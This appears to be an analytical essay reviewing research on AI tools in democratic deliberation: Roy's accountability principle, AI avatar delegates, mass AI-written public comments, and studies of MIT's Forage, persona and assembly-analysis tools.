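Roy's warning applies most directly to the avatar state, in which AI representatives would debate and decide for citizens. He, Lessig and Tang introduced the idea in *Conversation Networks* in 2025. The paper sets limits on AI's role but presents the avatar state as a question, framed by an old disagreement about democracy. The philosopher John Dewey believed all citizens could take part in governing themselves, given the right education and institutions. The journalist Walter Lippmann doubted this because he thought most people lacked the expertise, time or interest.

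An avatar for every citizen might seem to satisfy both Dewey and Lippmann. Everyone would take part, as Dewey hoped, without needing the spare time that Lippmann thought people lacked. The three authors also raised the possibility of a "techno-autocracy" in which power passes to whoever controls the AI.

By 2026 Roy had decided against the avatar state. The argument about consequences gives him a reason that the 2025 essay lacked. An avatar can argue for closing a school, but it has no child there and no neighbours to face afterwards. This would be true even if the avatar predicted its owner's views perfectly and no company could tamper with it.

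*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) takes the position Roy attacks. It proposes giving each citizen an AI agent as a political delegate and presents this as a way back to direct democracy.

Such delegates would in principle meet Roy's test if citizens answered for them, much as a client is bound by what a lawyer agrees to. But citizens would need to know what their agents were saying, and Habermolt's users seldom corrected theirs, so many would probably be answering for positions they had never read.

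The secret ballot is a better objection to Roy. Voters don't have to justify their votes to anyone, and secrecy exists partly so that nobody can make them, so an avatar that only cast a vote would take away little accountability. Accountability would be lost if avatars replaced elected representatives, who have to answer for their words at the next election. Roy's argument is much stronger against machines that debate and legislate than against machines that vote.

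### Public comments and the price of a name

Roy published his October proposal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* under the title "Who stands behind the words?". Dizikes introduces it with the example of a comment period, when a government agency invites the public to respond to a draft policy. Officials have dealt with mass-produced fake comments for years and have mostly learned to spot them. But an LLM can make each comment read as though a different resident wrote it, which makes the fakes harder to dismiss.

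For example, an essay on the website Counterpoint describes about 20,000 AI-generated comments sent to a public agency in Southern California. Staff contacted some of the people named as authors, and at least three replied that they had sent nothing and had not known about the comments. These replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 comments used someone's name without permission. The same practice corrupted the US debate over net neutrality in 2017, before chatbots could have written the comments.

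It is unclear how common the problem has become. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that recent energy projects and green regulations have drawn high volumes of comments, often produced with the help of automation and AI. But in *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, Wallsten ran an AI detector on every comment in proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, and found no flood of AI-written comments. Those proceedings concerned the move to internet-based telephone networks and the modernisation of space rules. Both findings may be right, because technical subjects like these probably attract fewer organised campaigns than energy disputes do.

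Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that look AI-generated. This would be a poor way to apply Roy's idea, because a detector estimates how someone produced a text and doesn't show whether anyone stands behind it. A resident who writes poor English might use a chatbot to word a real complaint about a bus route. The detector would flag that comment, though the resident is willing to answer for it. It would pass a comment that a paid campaigner typed by hand under a stolen name.

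Roy's principle suggests an approach closer to that of the Southern California staff, who contacted people and asked whether the words were theirs. An agency could send every commenter a confirmation message, or check a random sample when a campaign looks suspicious. That would catch stolen names, but it would not stop people from confirming a form letter they had barely read, which they could also do before AI.

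Requiring someone to answer for every public text would harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A tenant complaining about a landlord, or a worker describing safety violations, may speak only if nobody can trace the complaint. Such a requirement would also conflict with the American legal tradition of protecting anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

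Listeners' rights are also at stake. The Free Speech Center reports that Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots produced, even though she would not call it speech. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a panel recorded in September by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that people in government will want to control the information and viewpoints that AI gives the public. She thought this was probably the largest First Amendment danger in the area. If officials could discard any text that lacked an answerable author, they could use that as an excuse to discard texts they disliked.

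Roy's projects are less strict than the slogan. The Newark portal identifies its young speakers by first name only, so a stranger who hears one of them describe a bad school has no way to challenge them. But the organisers met the speakers and know they exist. An agency could do the same by verifying each commenter privately and publishing the comment without a name. The agency, or a trusted outside body, would then hold a list of everyone who had complained. A worker's protection when reporting an employer would depend on how secure that list was and how willing its keeper was to resist a demand for it.

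## What studies of the tools have found

Even when an agency knows that real people wrote all the comments, it must still work out what thousands of them said. AI can now sort and summarise the comments in hours, but a summary leaves most of the material out, and officials may never learn what is missing. Beth Simone Noveck, who teaches public servants how to consult the public, proposes five standards for listening in this way in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026). A summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, and be clearly connected to a decision that matters. Readers should be able to trace it back to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest it.

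Roy co-wrote most of the studies of his center's tools, often with the people who built them. Praise from users in these studies is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison or count that could have shown that a tool worked poorly.

### Finding and tagging passages

*AI-assisted sensemaking* (Kabbara, Phan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying the process that Cortico's partners use. It presents case studies of pilots in which researchers gave community partners a prototype of an AI-assisted tool. Cortico names four pilot partners for its AI features, including Be Heard Durham and Maine ED 2050, an education project. Jennifer Chace, who founded the Maine project, praised Cortico's care over the ethics of tools that high school students would use. Her praise is good evidence that the partners felt respected, but it doesn't show whether the suggested tags were right.

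Case studies can show that volunteers are able to use a tool. To learn whether the tool saves time or improves the themes, researchers would need a second team to analyze the same recordings without it.

In *Sensemaking*, an MIT thesis, Jean-Charles (2023) invited people who had taken part in a recorded conversation to find the themes in it, then compared their labels with the researchers' and with computer-generated ones. There is no correct set of labels to check the others against. For example, if the participants label a passage "being ignored" and the software labels it "service quality", neither label is simply wrong, but there is more reason to trust the participants' label because they know what they meant.

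Checking tags one at a time could also miss a more general problem. *Beyond One User and One Model* (2026) argues that confident machine-written codes can anchor analysts before they engage with the raw data, so that they approve labels when they should be debating what a passage means. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than an experimental result. A codebook that people have already argued over gives some protection, which would be lost if AI generated the codebook.

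Forage, another of the center's prototypes, is a search engine for recorded conversations that uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the transcripts for the passages most relevant to a user's question, then has an LLM write an answer based on them. The user sees both the excerpts and an analysis with citations, according to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Forage* page.

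Forage's citations make it easy to trace an answer to its sources, but they don't guarantee that the answer represents those sources faithfully. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, notes that an LLM can override the documents it is supposed to rely on, and that one restricted to what they explicitly say could not draw useful inferences. The LLM also writes only from what the search retrieved, so an answer can cite a real passage for every sentence and still leave out the people who disagreed, and the citations would not reveal the omission.

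Schroeder, Beeferman and colleagues (2025) tried Forage with journalists at NPR, the American public radio network, and with municipal staff in Durham, North Carolina. The users valued finding content quickly but had some difficulty asking questions in ordinary language. They used Forage less to search for particular passages than to synthesise insights across conversations, which is the kind of output that is hardest to check.

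Schroeder and colleagues wrote that Forage's performance urgently needs systematic evaluation. Their 2025 study provides much more information about what people want from Forage than about how often its answers mislead them.

### The ideas an assembly leaves behind

*An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), the most useful of the center's studies, examines what is lost between a conversation and its official record. The researchers recorded 19 MIT undergraduates who met for three days to deliberate on campus sustainability. Every student wore a microphone, and the recordings total more than 40 hours. The students drafted 29 recommendations, and the 16 that won at least 80% approval went to the university's Office of Sustainability.

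The researchers had an LLM, OpenAI's o3-mini, pick out every suggestion in the transcripts, which gave them 488. They then converted the suggestions and recommendations into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, to find the 100 suggestions furthest from any final recommendation. Of these, 54 were concrete proposals, and the researchers judged 13 to be workable ideas that the assembly had overlooked.

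The count of 13 is probably too low, because the researchers did not have time to analyse the other 388 suggestions, though those were closer to something the students had recommended. But the students may have had good reasons for dropping ideas that look workable to a researcher, and the study could not establish why they dropped any of the 13.

The count also depends on o3-mini finding the suggestions students made. The researchers read some conversations in full and report almost no missed suggestions. For a wider check, they used a second LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose analysis included a caution that a stricter prompt might miss subtle suggestions and that such misses are hard to spot without the full transcript. If so, the method may work least well for hesitant speakers.

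Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used the LLM to collect, in order, everything a student had said about a given proposal. On the second day the students approved a recommendation that MIT divest its endowment from fossil fuels. The next day an expert explained that fossil fuels made up a tiny share of the endowment and that divesting would be difficult. Seven students withdrew their support, taking the proposal below 80% approval. Officials who saw only the final list, and not the students' comments, might have concluded that the students opposed divestment, but at least one of the seven still valued it in principle and had come to doubt that it was practical.

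A record like this would preserve disagreement well, and the quotations make it traceable. But an LLM selects the evidence for what each person believes. In the published example, the student's own survey answer confirmed the change of mind. A city that adopts the method should let delegates correct their profiles before any official reads them.

### Speaking for people who are not in the room

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a different tool, apparently in the same assembly, since the number of students, the length and the stated goal all match. The students were young, educated and already committed to sustainability, and no university staff took part. The tool was meant to add the perspectives of some of the people who were missing.

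Groups of four or five students spent half an hour drafting questions for an expert panel while software transcribed their discussion. GPT-4o, an LLM, then generated three fictional people with a stake in the decision, each with an age, income, political leaning and life story. They were often small local business owners or university facilities staff. The students chose one of these personas and read what it disagreed with and what it thought they had missed. They could also have it propose a question for the panel.

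The students gave the exercise an average of 6.16, apparently out of seven, for sparking discussion of missing perspectives. The AI-written questions scored lower, at 5.42, because some were general or repeated what the group already had. Most never reached the panel, but two groups adopted questions about the cost of green policies for small businesses.

The students' empathy towards people who disagreed with them about sustainability also rose, from 4.84 before the assembly to 5.53 after the first day. Fulay and Roy don't credit the tool with this, because the students had spent the day in other discussions and there was no control group. The researchers also didn't ask any business owners or facilities staff whether the personas sounded like them.

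The tool is hard to reconcile with Roy's rule against AI judging what other people feel or want. It prompts GPT-4o to give each persona beliefs and values, and to write in the first person about what that persona agrees and disagrees with. Roy accepts using AI to point out overlooked perspectives, but inventing a person to express them breaks his rule.

The detail that makes a persona engaging also makes it easy to believe. One student felt that the biographies represented "a real person that has a real problem", while another feared that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for them. Fulay and Roy could reply that the tool is a prompt for the imagination, not a form of representation. One facilitator suggested presenting it openly as role-play, which people are used to. This would help, but people could still find the personas too believable.

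The second student suggested a better solution, in which the AI would raise the missing points without inventing people to make them. It could also list the kinds of people the organisers should invite. A real member of the university's facilities staff could have told the students where the campus wastes energy.

Personas may also represent people inaccurately. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies that found persistent mismatches between LLM personas and the demographic groups they were meant to represent. It adds that the usual tests check whether a persona holds the right opinion, but not whether it revises that opinion as a person would when given new information. That ability matters in a deliberation, where an actual business owner might have persuaded the students or been persuaded by them.

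### Trust in a decision that goes against you

In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, including Roy, ran a randomised experiment on "losers' consent", meaning whether people who lose a decision still accept it as fair.

The researchers recruited 181 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. All of them voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had already given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI interviewer about their lives and views. Independently of that, about half saw a display that arranged the interviewees by their predicted support for each proposal and let users hear them describe relevant experiences. Everyone then learned that each vote had gone against them.

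Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the display trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and reported understanding the decision better, by 0.77. These effects are large for an exercise in which users listened to about six minutes of audio. The display didn't measurably change support for the policies, so it seems to have made losing easier to accept without changing what people wanted. It also didn't consistently make them more curious about the others or more willing to engage with them. One participant said, "I don't feel any connection to a stranger just by hearing a story."

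The effect on trust was much smaller for people who had been interviewed, at about 0.18 standard deviations after subtracting the interaction that the paper reports. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took defeat harder. This is awkward for Roy, because participants in a conversation network have all told their own stories. The interview, though conducted by a machine, did make people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, which supports his view that being asked about one's experience matters.

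The display was also compared with a weak alternative. People who did not see it learned nothing about the other participants beyond the result, and one called the experience "so impersonal". A written list of reasons might have raised trust too, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of recorded voices from the effect of having any explanation.

More troubling, the display raised trust in results the researchers had fixed. They chose which interviewees each person saw so that the average predicted support matched the announced outcome and everyone lost. This is a reasonable way to study losing. But while some participants wondered whether the percentages were real, one took hearing their own recording as a sign that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine even though the selection was rigged, so higher trust in a process is not evidence that the process deserved it.

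The display also relied on GPT-4.1's predictions of how strongly each speaker would support each proposal, another judgment that Roy's rule would forbid. The model based these predictions on the interviews, and their average accuracy was 82%. Users could correct their own position, which meets Noveck's standard of contestability better than most of the center's tools do. But the researchers had already surveyed participants about their views, and used predictions partly to see how people would react to them. A real consultation would do better to ask people directly.

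### Whose views a summary might lose

Researchers could use Poole-Dayan and colleagues' method to test AI summaries directly. They would extract every view from a set of transcripts, find any that the summary leaves out, and check whether these came mostly from people in the minority. Findings on related tasks suggest the test is worth running.

In February 2026, MIT News reported research from the center which found that leading models answer questions less accurately for users with lower English proficiency, less formal education or origins outside the United States. The research did not test theme-finding, and a model might answer someone badly and still summarise their story well. But these are some of the people Cortico most wants to hear from, and it would be unwise to assume that the weakness is limited to answering questions.

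The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight, but Sharoff points out that support still tended to grow more for majority positions. So a statement can include dissenting views while the group moves away from them. This shift may only mean that the majority had better arguments, but checking the statement's wording would not reveal it.

LLMs can also help people who struggle with official language. Sharoff describes iDem, a European project that develops simplification tools for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. In its study of European Parliament and United Nations documents, between 92% and 96% of sentences needed simplifying. In one example, the software rewrote a sentence about life expectancy in Scotland to describe how long babies "were expected to live". It also rounded 76.8 years to 77, which lost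 some precision but would be harmless for most readers.

Sharoff also suggests using LLMs to turn personal stories into the structured arguments that institutions take seriously. Roy would rather have officials listen to the stories. Officials could have both if each argument came with a link to the recording, and the speaker should approve the argument before officials see it.

### Who would agree to take part

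Everyone in the center's studies had agreed to use an AI tool or to join an event that involved one. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed a broader group of 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, three to be done by a human and three by an AI. After each one, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality of the process.

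Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task, and the quality rating was 0.29 points lower. These differences are modest, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI responded similarly to both versions, while sceptics were more reluctant to join. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide because it does not follow the familiar divisions by education and income.

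Respondents particularly disliked AI for summarising content, highlighting arguments and aggregating opinions, but were fairly relaxed about AI fact-checking. This is a problem for Cortico and the center, whose tools do much of this work. However, the survey offered only a human or an AI for each task, while Cortico has a person use AI suggestions and reject them if they choose. Respondents were also judging descriptions of tools they had not tried. People who used the Habermas Machine preferred its statements to a human mediator's, so people may object less after using the tools.

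Advertising AI analysis may deter some sceptics from taking part, and a survey of participants would not include them. Organisers could measure this loss by sending out two versions of an invitation, one that mentions AI and one for a process without it, and comparing who accepts.

### What officials did with the results

These studies offer least on Noveck's last standard, a connection to decisions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues follow the students' ideas as far as the Office of Sustainability but do not examine what the office did with them. Fulay and colleagues simulated the decisions, so no official was involved. Noveck and her co-authors have warned that consultation without action risks becoming "performative listening" and breeding cynicism. A survey taken on the day would be too early to detect this.

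Madison's police commission gave stronger evidence of a connection, but that was before the LLM tools. Durham would be a good place to look for a newer example because its municipal staff have already tried Forage. A researcher could record what the staff asked, check the answers against the transcripts, and return a year later to see whether the city had changed anything as a result.
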